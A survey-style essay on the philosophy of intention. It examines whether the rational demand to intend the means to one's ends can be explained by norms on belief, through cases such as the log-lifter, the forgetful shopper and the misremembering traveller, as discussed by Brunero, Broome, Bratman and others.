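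Brunero argues that intentions can conflict irrationally even if the strong belief thesis is false. He imagines a farmer who grows apples, oranges, plums, pears and peaches. Every day the farmer picks four of the five at random and takes them to market. A shopper who knows this intends to buy apples, intends to buy oranges, and so on for all five. Like the man who intends to visit three friends, she can have all five intentions on Audi's thesis, since each fruit has an 80 per cent chance of being there. But she is irrational to have them all, because she knows she can't carry them all out.

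The example answers Velleman if he meant that intentions would not have to be consistent unless they involved belief in success, but not if he meant that nobody has found another explanation of *why* they have to be consistent. Brunero grants that explaining this is hard and leaves the question open. Marušić and Schwenkler compare intending with imagining. A person can rationally imagine rain while believing that it is sunny, because imagining something does not commit her to its being true. They argue that if her intentions have to fit with her beliefs, then intentions must be held to a standard of truth, as beliefs are. Someone who rejects this needs another account of why the shopper is irrational.

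### The bookstore, the log and the carbon copies

Bratman imagines a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookstore on his way home. He knows that once he is on his bicycle he tends to go onto "autopilot" and ride straight home, so he doesn't believe that he will stop, though he doesn't believe that he won't, either. Brunero adds a man who intends to lift a heavy log that has fallen onto his porch and has no view about whether he will succeed. The log-lifter doubts that his effort will be enough, whereas the cyclist doubts that he will even make the turn.

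In Davidson's example, a man presses hard on a sheet of paper, intending to make ten carbon copies, but doubts that the impression is going through. If all ten copies come out, Davidson says, the man made them intentionally, although he did not believe that he was making them. Alonso adapts the case from an action already under way to a plan for later. The man could intend now to make ten copies this afternoon, and already doubt that he will succeed.

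The adaptation matters because doing something intentionally differs from intending to do it. A darts novice who intends to hit the bullseye and does so by sheer luck arguably doesn't hit it intentionally. Experiments on how ordinary people use these words have mostly concerned "intentionally". In some experiments that described skilled and habitual actions, most participants said that people were intentionally doing things they did not know they were doing. This supports Davidson's verdict on the carbon copier. People's intuitions about actions with only a small chance of success are more complicated, and *Luck and Intentional Action* proposes a causal explanation of them.

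These results are weaker evidence about intention itself. Knobe and Burra, in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, discuss findings that people judge whether someone had an *intention* by her state of mind, but are influenced by whether the behaviour was morally good or bad when they judge whether she acted *intentionally*. So people who say that the man made ten copies intentionally might still disagree about whether he intended to make them.

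### Does the log-lifter intend only to try?

Harman suggested that people in such cases intend only to try. The log-lifter believes that he will try to lift the log, so his intention has a matching belief. People do say "I intend to try" when they mean that they intend to do something but doubt that they will succeed. This usage doesn't help the strong belief thesis, because Harman's reply requires that the man intends to try to lift the log and does *not* intend to lift it.

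This seems forced for the cyclist. Holton points out that there is no obstacle to stopping at the bookstore that he would have to try to overcome. If he absentmindedly rides home, it seems more natural to say that he forgot to try than that he tried and failed. *Why Cognitivism?* notes that his doubts about whether he will stop are also doubts about whether he will try to stop. Even an intention to try would then come without the belief that he will try.

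Velleman develops another of Harman's suggestions, that "intend" has two senses. People use it for plans, which they regard as settled once they have finished deliberating, and for goals, which they pursue without regarding success as settled. The log-lifter has the goal of lifting the log but does not plan on lifting it. If the strong belief thesis is only about plans, he is not a counterexample to it.

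Brunero argues that even if these replies save the thesis, they make it useless to the cognitivist. Suppose the log-lifter believes that the log will stay where it is unless he intends to bend his knees, and he doesn't intend to bend them. He seems to be at fault in the same way as the traveller. But if he intends only to try, his beliefs are these:

```
1. I will try to lift the log.                    [from his intention]
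2. I will lift the log only if I intend to
   bend my knees.                                 [his belief about the means]
3. I can try to lift the log without intending
   to bend my knees.                              [his belief about trying]
```

Belief closure does not take him from these beliefs to "I intend to bend my knees", because the second belief is about lifting the log and he believes only that he will try to lift it. He isn't even means-end incoherent, because he doesn't think he has to bend his knees to try. Last time he tried with his legs straight and failed.

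Distinguishing plans from goals has a similar result. If lifting the log is only a goal, the strong belief thesis does not imply that the man believes he will lift it, so the derivation can't begin. But he still seems at fault for not intending to bend his knees.

Brunero's dilemma is that if the man intends to lift the log, the strong belief thesis is false, and if he doesn't, the thesis may be true but can't explain what is wrong with him. A cognitivist might say that some other demand applies to goals, but would then have to explain that demand too.

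### What trying takes

Archer, in *Trying Cognitivism*, replies that a log-lifter who keeps his legs straight, knowing that this won't work, isn't trying to lift the log. He builds on Jennifer Hornsby's idea that trying to do something is roughly doing what one can to do it. Archer proposes that a person tries to do something only if she does everything she believes is necessary for it and correctly believes is entirely up to her. On this view, someone who says she is trying to start her car but won't put the key in the ignition is not trying. If the log-lifter already knew last time that he had to bend his knees, he wasn't trying then either. If he has learned this since, he may have been trying then, but the same effort would not count as trying now.

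On this account, if the log-lifter intends to try, he believes that he will do everything that is both necessary and up to him. He also believes that bending his knees is one of those things. If he does not believe that he will bend them, he violates belief closure. A teacher violates it in the same way if she believes that everyone in her class will pass and that John is in her class, but does not believe that John will pass.

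This explains why the log-lifter should *believe* that he will bend his knees. To connect that belief with an intention, Archer adopts a version of means-end coherence from Ross's *How to be a Cognitivist about Practical Reason* (2009), which also explains norms on intention by norms on belief. This version requires people to intend whatever they believe to be a necessary means to their ends, even if they don't believe that *intending* the means is necessary. Omitting that condition makes the requirement look more like belief closure. But without it, Broome's traveller to Venice would have to intend to wake at six, although he expects the donkey to wake him anyway. The log-lifter could also believe that he will bend his knees because he always does, without intending to.

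Brunero's cyclist is a harder case for Archer than his log-lifter. On Archer's account, an action is not entirely up to a person if he isn't confident that he will remember to do it, so the cyclist may think that nothing he must do to reach the bookstore is entirely up to him. Archer uses this to show that the cyclist can still count as intending to try. But then the account doesn't explain why the cyclist should intend to turn left on Bookstore Lane, which he knows he must do to get there, so Brunero's objection stands in this case.

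### Beliefs with conditions attached

Marušić and Schwenkler defend the link between intention and belief without appealing to trying. They hold that an intention is a belief based on practical reasoning. A student might conclude "I am going to fail this exam" because she hasn't studied, or because she thinks failing will impress someone she loves. In the second case, her belief is an intention. When people seem to have an intention without the belief, Marušić and Schwenkler say, they have a partial intention and an equally partial belief.

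Sometimes a person intends to do something without believing that she will because she hasn't quite made up her mind. Annie intends to go to a party but may end up watching Netflix. At other times the intention is firm but conditional. Petra intends to fly to Paris if the airline workers aren't on strike, and she firmly believes that she will if they aren't, so she won't book a hotel room that she can't cancel. Similarly, a basketball player may believe that he will make a free throw as long as he doesn't shoot it wrongly, and a cyclist may believe that he will stop as long as he doesn't go onto autopilot.

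Some of these conditions make the belief nearly trivial. "I will make the shot unless I shoot it wrongly" is close to "I will make the shot unless I miss", which is true of any shot. Lennertz raises a different problem. On a busy Friday, someone tells her roommate, "I will probably go to the store today." The roommate can understand this without knowing of any particular condition, and the speaker may not have one in mind. But if the speaker then lends out her only means of getting there, the car, for the whole day, her roommate can fairly complain. The demand to intend the means seems to apply to the speaker, although she is only fairly confident that she will go.

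Lennertz leaves open whether she has an ordinary intention or a partial one that does not commit her to going. If it is ordinary, the strong belief thesis is false. If it is partial, a cognitivist still has to explain why it puts her under this demand.

Beliefs with conditions could help explain what is wrong with the log-lifter. Suppose he believes that he will lift the log unless it is too heavy, and that he will lift it only if he intends to bend his knees. He also knows that he doesn't intend to bend them. These beliefs imply that the log is too heavy, but he has no evidence for this, so something is wrong with his beliefs. Marušić and Schwenkler do not offer this explanation, and they deny that the coherence requirements on intentions derive from those on beliefs. One can therefore accept their whole case for identifying intentions with beliefs and still reject cognitivism about means-end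 coherence.

### How little belief would be enough?

Other philosophers require only partial belief. David Pears held that a person who intends to do something must have some confidence that she will do it, but any degree above zero is enough. On his view, someone can intend to climb Everest while thinking she will probably fail. Setiya suggests that a person who intends to do something must at least be more confident that she will do it than she would otherwise be.

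Holton matches partial beliefs with partial intentions. In one of his examples, a man plans to move a fallen tree off his driveway with a crowbar. If that fails, he will cut it up with a chainsaw, and if that fails too, he will drag it away with a car. Holton thinks the man partially intends to use each method, and that partial intentions need not be consistent with one another. A reviewer of his *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* objects that we can describe the case equally well using full intentions if we specify their contents correctly. The man could fully intend to use the chainsaw *if the crowbar fails*.

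Even a small degree of confidence would help to explain the log-lifter's mistake. If he is certain that he will lift the log only if he now intends to bend his knees, he cannot coherently think that lifting it is more probable than his having that intention:

```
P(I will lift the log) ≤ P(I now intend to bend my knees)
```

If he is also certain that he has no such intention, both probabilities must be zero. But on Pears's view he can't intend to lift the log unless he gives himself some chance of lifting it. This argument resembles the derivation from the Very Weak Belief Thesis and also depends on his being certain about the means and aware of his own intentions.

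Partial belief explains coordination less well. Suppose the man who intends to visit New York is 40 per cent confident that he will be there next weekend. Alonso points out that, other things being equal, he will be readier to plan on fixing his garage door at home than on having dinner with his friend in New York. Requiring more than 50 per cent confidence would bring back the original problem, since people with no settled view about whether they will succeed are often less confident than that. With a lower threshold, someone could intend to do something while being 70 per cent confident that she won't, which may be enough for her to believe that she will fail. Alonso concludes that partial belief accounts for the counterexamples but fails to explain much of what the link between intention and belief was supposed to explain.

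Anscombe's prisoner, who is certain that he will give in under torture, is a problem even for Pears. On Pears's view, the prisoner does not intend to hold out if he gives himself no chance of doing so. Marušić and Schwenkler could say that his intention is weak because he expects to abandon it. But he may be as resolute as anyone could be, and certain only because he knows what torture does to people. If he still intends never to give in, then a person can intend something without any confidence that it will happen.

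A cognitivist might be able to accept this, because it is unclear whether the demand to intend the means applies to the prisoner. Suppose he believes that he will hold out only if he intends to recite poems to himself, but is certain that he will give in even if he intends to recite them. It is hard to see why he would be irrational if he lacked that intention.

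## Can your beliefs be coherent while your intentions are not?

Even if the critics are wrong about the log-lifter and the cyclist, and anyone who intends to do something believes that he will do it, the cognitivist still has to explain how a requirement on the traveller's beliefs produces a requirement on his intentions. Belief closure can lead the traveller to believe that he intends to buy a ticket, but means-end coherence requires him to actually intend to buy one.

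Broome, in *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, sets out two assumptions that would close this gap:

```
A. If you intend the end, you believe that you intend it, and
   if you do not intend the means, you believe that you do not.
B. If you believe that you intend the end, you believe that it
   will come about.
```

If A and B were both always true, anyone in the traveller's position would have inconsistent beliefs. He would believe that he will be in New York, that he won't be there unless he buys a ticket, that he won't buy a ticket unless he intends to, and that he doesn't intend to. Broome rejects A but accepts B, which many philosophers would not.

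### The forgotten plan

His counterexample elaborates one of Bratman's. A man always shops on Fridays. In July he learns that the shops will be closed on the last Friday in August, so he decides to go on the Thursday that week. By early August this has slipped his mind, and if anyone asked, he would say that he was going on the Friday as usual. But his decision still stands. When the week comes he will remember it, write a shopping list on Wednesday evening and go on Thursday. So in early August he intends to go on the Thursday but doesn't believe that he does, and he wrongly believes that he intends to go on the Friday.

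The traveller could make the same sort of mistake about the ticket. Perhaps he compared fares last night and went to bed without choosing one, and this morning he remembers the matter as settled. His attitudes are then these:

```
He intends:          to travel to New York.
He does not intend:  to buy a ticket.
He believes:         I will travel to New York.
                     I will travel to New York only if I intend
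                     to buy a ticket.
                     I intend to buy a ticket.
```

His beliefs are consistent and satisfy belief closure, but he is still means-end incoherent. The derivations that start from weaker claims about intention don't cover his case either, because they require him to believe that he lacks the intention.

A man who misremembers deciding to buy a plane ticket would sincerely say that he intends to buy one, but he can still lack that intention. If he had it, he would be disposed to keep the money aside and to book before the flight filled up, and a man who merely misremembers need not be disposed to do either. A question about the ticket could soon prompt him to decide, but until he does, he has the combination of attitudes that means-end coherence forbids.

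### Is the mistake itself irrational?

A cognitivist could accept this description and say that the traveller's beliefs are faulty after all. Harman claims that being wrong about one's own intentions in this way is a kind of incoherence. This has some plausibility, because the mismatch is between two parts of the traveller's own mind. But false beliefs aren't usually incoherent, so a cognitivist has to explain why this one is. A woman who wrongly believes that she has forgiven her brother is also mistaken about her own mind, and it would be strange to call her incoherent for that reason alone. And if the traveller's belief is at fault because it doesn't match his *intentions*, he has broken a norm about intentions as well as beliefs, which is the kind of norm cognitivists hoped to avoid.

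Harman could answer that an intention is a kind of belief, so the norm is only about beliefs. Archer works out what means-end coherence would look like if we replaced "intends to" with "believes that" throughout:

```
If you believe that E, and believe that E only if you believe
that M, then you believe that M.
```

This norm is different from belief closure, and neither implies the other. Archer finds this norm odd because few facts depend on what anyone believes about them. If kidnappers blindfolded a man and took him to Paris, he would be in Paris whether or not he believed that he was in France. The norm would apply to the traveller, because his trip does depend on his intention and so, on this view, on a belief. But belief closure would still require him only to believe "I believe that I will buy a ticket", and people can be wrong about what they believe, too.

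Setiya tries to show that the mistake is irrational by examining the inference that would lead to it. Suppose the traveller infers "I intend to buy a ticket" from his beliefs about the trip. If he doesn't intend to buy one, the conclusion is false, so the inference is unsound. If he does intend to buy one, he already knows this and learns nothing from the inference. Since such an inference can never be both sound and informative, Setiya concludes that it would be irrational to form the belief in this way, which leaves the traveller with the option of forming the intention.

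The argument helps with a traveller who has noticed that something is missing and wonders how to fill the gap, but not with the one who misremembers. That traveller didn't infer that he intends to buy a ticket. He relied on his memory, which is normally reasonable. An unsound inference also isn't always irrational, because someone with good evidence for a false premise can reason properly to a false conclusion.

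The case of the forgetful shopper also casts doubt on the claim that a person who has an intention already knows he has it. Suppose someone reminds him in early August that the shops will be closed that Friday. He knows that he never goes a week without shopping, and he remembers that in July he planned all his August errands. He could soundly infer that he intends to go on the Thursday, and he would thereby learn that he has this intention.

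### Does ignorance excuse him?

Brunero thinks the cognitivist's best reply is to deny that the misremembering traveller is irrational. This is more plausible than it sounds, because ignorance excuses people in similar cases. Someone who has no idea that he needs a ticket isn't means-end incoherent for not intending to buy one. The doctoral student isn't irrational for not yet intending to submit her final paperwork if she believes, even falsely, that she will intend to when the time comes. If a false belief about her future intentions can excuse her, Brunero asks, why couldn't a false belief about his present intentions excuse the traveller?

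But of the three, only the misremembering traveller has the full combination of attitudes that means-end coherence forbids. The student doesn't believe that she needs to intend to do the paperwork *now*, and the man who knows nothing about tickets doesn't believe that he needs one, so neither needs an excuse.

A cognitivist could restrict the requirement to intentions about which a person has correct beliefs. Broome replies that nobody would accept the same restriction for beliefs. If a man believes that the sea is wet and also believes that it is not, he is at fault even if he has never considered whether he has these beliefs. We have no beliefs about most of our beliefs, so the restriction would exempt them. Broome sees no reason to treat intentions differently except a prior conviction that rationality must be a cognitive matter, which he calls "pure dogmatism".

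Brunero doesn't rely much on the excuse. He points out that derivations from the strong belief thesis face the same difficulty, so the difficulty is no reason to prefer them to his version. That is fair as a comparison between cognitivist theories, but it leaves all of them without an explanation of what is wrong with this traveller.

### Reasoning with what you believe you intend

Broome once had more sympathy for cognitivism. His paper "The Unity of Reasoning?" (2009) describes reasoning in which a person follows a norm on beliefs and ends up with an intention. In *A Defence of Broome's First-Order Model of Practical Reasoning* (2014), Botting reconstructs this reasoning process and defends a modified version.

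Broome starts from the idea that we can reason consciously only with attitudes that we are conscious of, and so believe we have. For the traveller to reason about his trip, he must believe that he intends to make it. Broome also held that anyone who believes that he intends to do something therefore believes that he will do it. This is weaker than the strong belief thesis, because it allows for forgotten intentions like the shopper's. It gives the traveller the first line of an argument:

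```
1. I will travel to New York.
2. I will travel to New York only if I buy a ticket.
3. So I will buy a ticket.
```

If he keeps the first two beliefs, belief closure requires the third. But he also believes that he won't buy a ticket unless he intends to, so he can't rationally form the third belief without coming to believe that he intends to buy one. Normally he can come to believe this only by forming the intention. So making his beliefs coherent also makes his intentions coherent.

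This doesn't work for a traveller who falsely believes that he already intends to buy a ticket. He can reach the third line without forming any new intention, so on Broome's account his false belief blocks the reasoning that would have led him to form one. Broome accepted this result and concluded that belief closure explains means-end coherence to the extent that reasoning can bring people to satisfy it. For cases like this one, he left open whether means-end coherence is not a genuine requirement or is one that reasoning can't always satisfy.

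Even in the normal case, belief closure doesn't require the intention. Botting says the link between intending to buy a ticket and believing that one intends to is merely causal. People usually get the belief by forming the intention, but no norm in Broome's account requires them to get it that way. A belief the traveller got by misreading his diary would satisfy belief closure equally well.

Bratman argues that a false belief doesn't have to block the reasoning either. He imagines a patient who needs physical therapy to get better and wrongly believes that he already intends to have it. The patient goes over the case for therapy again, and this time he actually comes to intend it. So reasoning *can* bring someone with this false belief to satisfy means-end coherence, and by Broome's own standard belief closure should then be able to explain why he is required to satisfy it. But it can't,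 because his beliefs already satisfied belief closure before he went over the case again.

Botting replies that we should read Broome more charitably, as saying that no process of reasoning is *guaranteed* to produce an intention. That is true, but reasoning isn't guaranteed to produce a belief either. Broome gives the example of someone who believes that platypuses lay eggs, and that if they lay eggs, they are not mammals. She may be so convinced that platypuses are mammals that she can't bring herself to conclude that they aren't. Her beliefs are still inconsistent, and the norms of belief still apply to her.

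Botting also doubts how much the account explains. A person usually becomes means-end incoherent before his beliefs are at fault, and may remain so after he has corrected them. Botting worries that Broome may have given us a way to detect means-end incoherence rather than a theory of it. In the later *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, Broome himself takes the case of the forgetful shopper to show that means-end incoherence needn't involve any fault in belief, and goes on to assume that cognitivism is false. He now thinks that people reason directly with their intentions, without needing beliefs to stand in for them. Someone who intends to attend a conference, and believes that he must register for it and that registering is up to him, can reason straight to an intention to register.

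### Which way should the traveller revise?

People may rarely have false beliefs about their own intentions, and a cognitivist might be willing to concede those cases. But Brunero has another argument, which applies to a traveller who knows exactly what he intends.

When someone's beliefs violate belief closure, how she corrects them matters. Suppose a woman believes that the bakery is shut today, and that if it is shut there will be no queue outside. She then sees a long queue. She could restore coherence by refusing to believe that there is a queue, but that would be irrational, because her evidence for the queue is much better than her evidence that the bakery is shut. She should conclude that the bakery is open. Norms of belief forbid certain combinations of beliefs, and they also determine which belief we should change, given what we take our evidence to be.

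On Brunero's version of cognitivism, the traveller believes that he doesn't intend to buy a ticket and that he certainly won't get to New York without this intention, but he hasn't concluded that he won't get there.

A man might intend to travel to New York and believe that he must buy a ticket to get there, yet not intend to buy one. If his belief about the ticket is well supported, and he has no reason to revise it, he should keep it. He also has strong evidence that he doesn't intend to buy a ticket, since introspection is usually reliable about intentions and nothing suggests it is wrong here. So he should conclude that he certainly won't go, and in doing so he will stop intending to go. In almost every case, norms of evidence would require a means-end incoherent person to abandon his end.

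This seems wrong. The traveller can also resolve the incoherence by forming an intention to buy a ticket, which is probably the better response in general, if either is. Suppose a man intends to give his sister a kidney and realises that he doesn't yet intend to sign the consent form, without which the surgeons won't operate. It would be perverse for him to treat this as evidence about himself and conclude that she won't get the kidney. Brunero adds that if cognitivism were true, we should be tempted to replace the wide-scope requirement with a narrow one requiring people to give up their ends, but nobody seems to be.

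The argument also works against the strong belief thesis. On that thesis, the traveller could satisfy belief closure by believing that he intends to buy a ticket, but he has good evidence that he doesn't intend to. Unless something changes, he should stop believing that he will go.

### Does forming the intention change the evidence?

A cognitivist can reply that if the traveller decides to buy a ticket, he will no longer have evidence that he doesn't intend to buy one, so he can drop that belief without ignoring any evidence. Norms of evidence forbid him to drop it while he still lacks the intention, but they don't forbid him to form the intention.

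This shows that norms of belief permit him to decide to buy a ticket, not that they require him to. Someone sitting in a dark room can turn on the light, and she should then stop believing that the room is dark, but norms of evidence don't require her to turn it on. Similarly, they determine what the traveller should believe given that he doesn't intend to buy a ticket, but not whether he should form that intention. As Broome puts it, "Theoretical reasoning cannot possibly give you an intention." A defender of cognitivism might reply that permitting the intention is enough, because means-end coherence is itself neutral between the ways of satisfying it. But the norms of evidence aren't neutral, because even before the traveller decides anything, they require him to conclude that he won't go.

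The cognitivist could question this by looking at the timing. If the traveller can still decide about the ticket in a minute, it isn't true that he will get to New York only if he intends *now* to buy one. His present lack of an intention is then poor evidence that he won't go. If he will get there only if he intends now to buy one, he is too late to reason his way to the intention, because reasoning takes time. This point, which Broome credits to Setiya, is a problem for anyone who thinks that people reason in order to satisfy means-end coherence.

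So perhaps a traveller who still has time to think never has to conclude that he won't go. This answers Brunero's objection, but it also means that the traveller's beliefs are in order while he is thinking, so no fault in them can explain why he should move from intending the trip to intending to buy a ticket. Strictly speaking, means-end coherence doesn't yet require him to do so either. Broome's solution is that rationality *permits* him to base an intention to buy a ticket on his intention to travel and his beliefs that he needs a ticket and that buying one is up to him. This permission applies before the requirement does, but it is a rule about forming intentions, and Broome doesn't derive it from the norms of belief.

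Marušić and Schwenkler would let the traveller decide without waiting for evidence. They think practical reasoning can make the belief "I will buy a ticket" rational, so he can ask whether the trip is worth the fare and, if it is, conclude that he will buy one. This is much closer to what people do. According to a familiar account, which *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) describes as promising, such reasoning works because reasons for an end are passed on to the means. On this account, a good reason to see New York gives the traveller a reason to buy a ticket.

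But a reason to see New York isn't evidence that he will buy a ticket. A cognitivist who lets that reason justify the belief "I will buy a ticket" accepts a standard for beliefs about one's own actions that doesn't apply to beliefs about the weather. That may be the correct view of intention, but it doesn't derive means-end coherence from the norms that govern belief in general. Ratoff's radical cognitivism can't use this standard, because on that view all practical norms are norms of evidence.

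### Requirements that belief doesn't explain

The enkratic requirement, which is to intend to do what one believes one ought to do, is a harder case for cognitivism than means-end coherence. Suppose a man believes that he ought to see a dentist but doesn't intend to. He may also believe, correctly, that he won't go. These two beliefs are consistent, and for many people both are true. The cognitivist could make some progress with the traveller's case because the traveller's belief about the ticket was about what *will* happen. But nothing about what the man will do follows from his belief that he ought to see a dentist.

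Means that aren't strictly necessary raise a similar problem. Suppose the traveller could fly or take a bus, and he thinks flying would be better in every way, but he intends to take the bus. He believes that he will get to New York, that he will go by bus, and that flying would be better, and these beliefs don't conflict. Broome has no doubt that people are required to intend what they believe to be the best means, though he admits he doesn't know how to state this requirement accurately. Preferences can also be irrational. Someone might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea without having any inconsistent beliefs about drinks.

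Archer notes that some cognitivists want to explain only means-end coherence, others also want to explain the consistency of intentions, and others every norm on intention. The more modest versions aren't refuted by a requirement they don't try to explain. But if we need a separate norm of intention for the man who won't see a dentist, accepting another for the traveller isn't much of a further assumption.

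In a later book, Brunero proposes a rival explanation, summarised in Lee (2025), that means-end incoherence guarantees some kind of failure. If the traveller is right that he won't get to New York without intending to buy a ticket, his intention to go there will fail. If he gets there anyway, his belief was false. This holds whatever he believes about his own intentions, so the explanation covers the traveller who misremembers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers want to explain coherence requirements in general this way. The approach does not obviously extend to the enkratic requirement, since the man's belief that he ought to see a dentist may be true, and he has no intention to go that could fail.

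The enkratic requirement can also help settle which way a person should revise. Suppose the traveller's mother is ill in New York and he believes he ought to visit her this afternoon. If he gives up the trip, he will be means-end coherent, but he won't intend to do what he believes he ought to do. As long as he keeps that belief and his belief about the ticket, he can satisfy both requirements only by forming an intention to buy the ticket. Under norms of evidence, he would look at his present state of mind and conclude that he isn't going.

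## What would make the demand a practical one?

If a fault in belief doesn't explain what is wrong with the traveller, perhaps the purpose of his intention to travel does.

### What plans do

People have too little time and attention to think everything through at the moment of acting, and some options may be gone by then. Bratman's planning theory starts from these limits. We decide some matters in advance and then treat them as decided. Most of these plans are partial, as when a traveller decides on Monday to go to New York on Friday but leaves open how he will get there.

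In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) says that partial plans settle practical questions, pose problems about means, filter the solutions and guide action. For example, a traveller who plans to go to New York on Friday no longer weighs it against San Francisco. He has to work out how to get there, he turns down a dentist's appointment for Friday afternoon, and on Friday he sets off. Millgram's review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* gives the example of a student who plans to study for the next two hours and so doesn't need to consider films, the gym or an extra shift at a restaurant.

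Plans bring these benefits only to people who fill them in and keep them consistent. If the traveller never settles how to get to New York, he will have cleared his afternoon for a trip that doesn't happen. If he plans to be in two cities at once, he can't rely on either plan when he makes others. The planning theory therefore explains the demands for both means-end coherence and consistent intentions, which the weaker belief theses couldn't do. It also covers the traveller who wrongly remembers deciding on a ticket, since his plan still has a gap.

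The theory also covers means that aren't strictly necessary. Millgram points out that there is rarely only one way to get something done. Suppose some friends need to kill time until the trains are running again, and sitting in a pizza place would do it. They can sensibly conclude that they should sit there, unless the pizza is bad, the music is annoying, or some other problem turns up. In that case they keep the goal and look for another way to reach it. Similarly, a traveller who could fly or take the bus doesn't have to do either in particular, but he has to choose one in time.

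### What intentions aim at

A cognitivist could accept all this and object that it shows only that the traveller manages his life badly. But he seems to be doing something closer to contradicting himself, the cognitivist could say. Beliefs can contradict one another because they represent the world as being a certain way. Hume held that reason discovers truth and falsehood, and that passions and actions, which represent nothing, can't be contrary to it. On this view, if we criticise an intention as unreasonable, we are really criticising a false belief behind it.

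An example from Broome, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites against Hume, makes this hard to accept. A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he will escape only if he intends to go through the open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. He has no false beliefs about his situation, yet he is obviously irrational.

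Bratman explains such cases by a parallel with belief. If belief aims at truth, as philosophers often say, it is a mistake to believe both that the sea is wet and that it isn't, because one of those beliefs must be false. Bratman proposes that intention aims at coordinated, effective control of action. Someone who intends to be in two cities at once is bound to fail in one of these intentions, and the man on the windowsill has an intention to live that isn't controlling what he does.

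On one reading, "aims" here refers to a function rather than to anyone's purpose, in the sense that the liver's function is to filter toxins from the blood. Lee (2025), in *Brunero's Non-Normative Disjunctivism and Means-Ends Reasoning*, attributes this reading to Velleman in the case of belief.

The parallel between belief and intention is a reply to the claim that only beliefs can be incoherent. An attitude can be part of an incoherent set only if it can succeed or fail and other attitudes can guarantee that it fails. A belief succeeds by being true and an intention by being carried out.

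But the parallel isn't exact. Whether my belief that it is raining achieves its aim depends only on whether it is raining, whereas on Bratman's view an intention also aims at coordination with the person's other intentions. A critic might say that he has built the demand for consistency into the aim that is supposed to explain it.

### The applicant and the squirrel

Suppose a man applies to two law schools, knowing that they coordinate their admissions so that at most one will admit him. He can't rationally intend to get into both, and it would be arbitrary to say that he intends to get into one and not the other. But he has the goal of getting into each school, and there is nothing wrong with having both goals.

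Suppose he believes he will get into the northern school only if he now intends to ask an old teacher for a reference, but he doesn't intend to ask. Unless he gives up on that school, he is at fault in much the same way as the traveller. So there can be pressure to take the means to a goal even when the goal is not an intention and doesn't have to be consistent with one's other goals.

The strong belief thesis can't explain this pressure, because the applicant doesn't believe that he will get into the northern school. (A cognitivist might do better with the weaker idea that nobody can pursue a goal he is certain to miss.) The need to coordinate one's plans can't explain it either, since he isn't trying to coordinate these two goals.

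The man with the log on his porch falls between the applicant and the traveller. He doesn't expect to succeed, but lifting the log is a settled objective for him. He has stopped deliberating about whether to do it, is working out how, and won't make plans that would prevent it. This seems enough for both demands to apply to him, whether or not we call his state an intention.

A squirrel trying to get nuts probably has no plans for next week and no beliefs about its own intentions. But if it can reach the nuts only along one branch, and it keeps going after them without ever trying that branch, something is wrong with how it pursues them. Its failure resembles the applicant's, though we might hesitate to call it irrational. This suggests that the pressure to take means comes from pursuing a goal at all, and that planning adds the demands to settle things in advance and to keep one's ends consistent.

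### Does willing an end commit you to the means?

Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, traces the demand to the act of willing. Kant wrote that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means within his power, so far as reason decisively influences his actions. Without that qualification, nobody could be means-end incoherent, because anyone who failed to will the means would not be willing the end. Korsgaard avoids this result by arguing that to will an end is to commit oneself to taking the means. A person can have this commitment and fail to honour it, much as someone can make a promise and break it.

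This explains why the traveller seems to be letting himself down, and not just failing to meet an outside standard. But Korsgaard adds that willing an end involves seeing some reason to pursue it. She also argues that there can be no requirement to take the means unless there are norms about which ends to adopt. The woman who buys rum against her better judgment is again a problem for this view. One could keep the idea of commitment and drop the endorsement, which would bring Korsgaard's view much closer to Bratman's.

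Korsgaard's second argument concerns someone who never lives up to such commitments. If I always let timidity, idleness or depression stop me, she says, then I never really will an end; one desire after another moves me, and I don't exist as an agent. But a traveller who fails only once, by not buying a ticket, remains an agent, so this argument doesn't explain what is wrong with him today. Finlay, in *Against All Reason*, compares the resulting advice to the advice to brush one's teeth, which one can reasonably ignore on many occasions. He also asks why nobody could reasonably choose to do without a self of this kind, given that Buddhists and others have recommended doing so.

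### The tortoise and the extra premise

An argument modelled on a story by Lewis Carroll shows that giving the traveller a further thought, such as "I should take the means to my ends", would not be enough.

In Carroll's 1895 story, Achilles tries to persuade a tortoise to accept a simple conclusion. The tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but not that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles offers another premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts this too and still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles can go on adding premises forever without success, because the tortoise doesn't reason from the premises it already has.

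Now imagine a traveller who never moves from his ends to the means, and suppose we give him the further end of taking the means:

```
End:     to travel to New York
Belief:  I will do that only if I intend to buy a ticket.

End:     to take the necessary means to my ends
Belief:  I will do that only if I intend to buy a ticket.

End:     to take the necessary means to the end just added
Belief:  I will do that only if I intend to buy a ticket.
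```

He can have all these ends and beliefs without intending to buy a ticket. Giving him the belief that he *ought* to take the means wouldn't help either, if he doesn't act on such beliefs. He needs a disposition to go from ends to means, and no further end or belief can replace it.

Philosophers have tried to draw larger conclusions from this. Peter Railton argues that someone who asks "Why should I be practically rational?" is already asking how it would serve her ends, so she is committed to instrumental rationality, which can't be just another end she might drop. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, she can think of it as a capacity she has and still ask why she should exercise it. James Dreier points out that we couldn't give any practical reason to someone who never reasoned from ends to means, and concludes that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental. That conclusion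 doesn't follow. Someone who can't reason by modus ponens (from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q") may be unable to respond to much of the evidence, but that evidence isn't about modus ponens, and she may have reason to believe things she can't infer.

Carroll's regress doesn't favour the practical account over cognitivism either. His own story is about belief, and a cognitivist can say that the traveller lacks a disposition to reason from one belief to another. The regress counts only against the view that accepting a rule is enough to follow it.

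### What reason is there to be coherent this time?

Kolodny's question also applies to particular occasions. A policy of filling in plans and not constantly reconsidering them is useful, but a person would sometimes do better to depart from it. According to Millgram, Bratman came to think that his original account faced the same problem as rule-utilitarianism. If we follow rules because they generally have good results, following one when we know that breaking it would be better looks like mere rule-worship. Similarly, someone who sticks to the norms of planning in such a case would seem to be worshipping plans.

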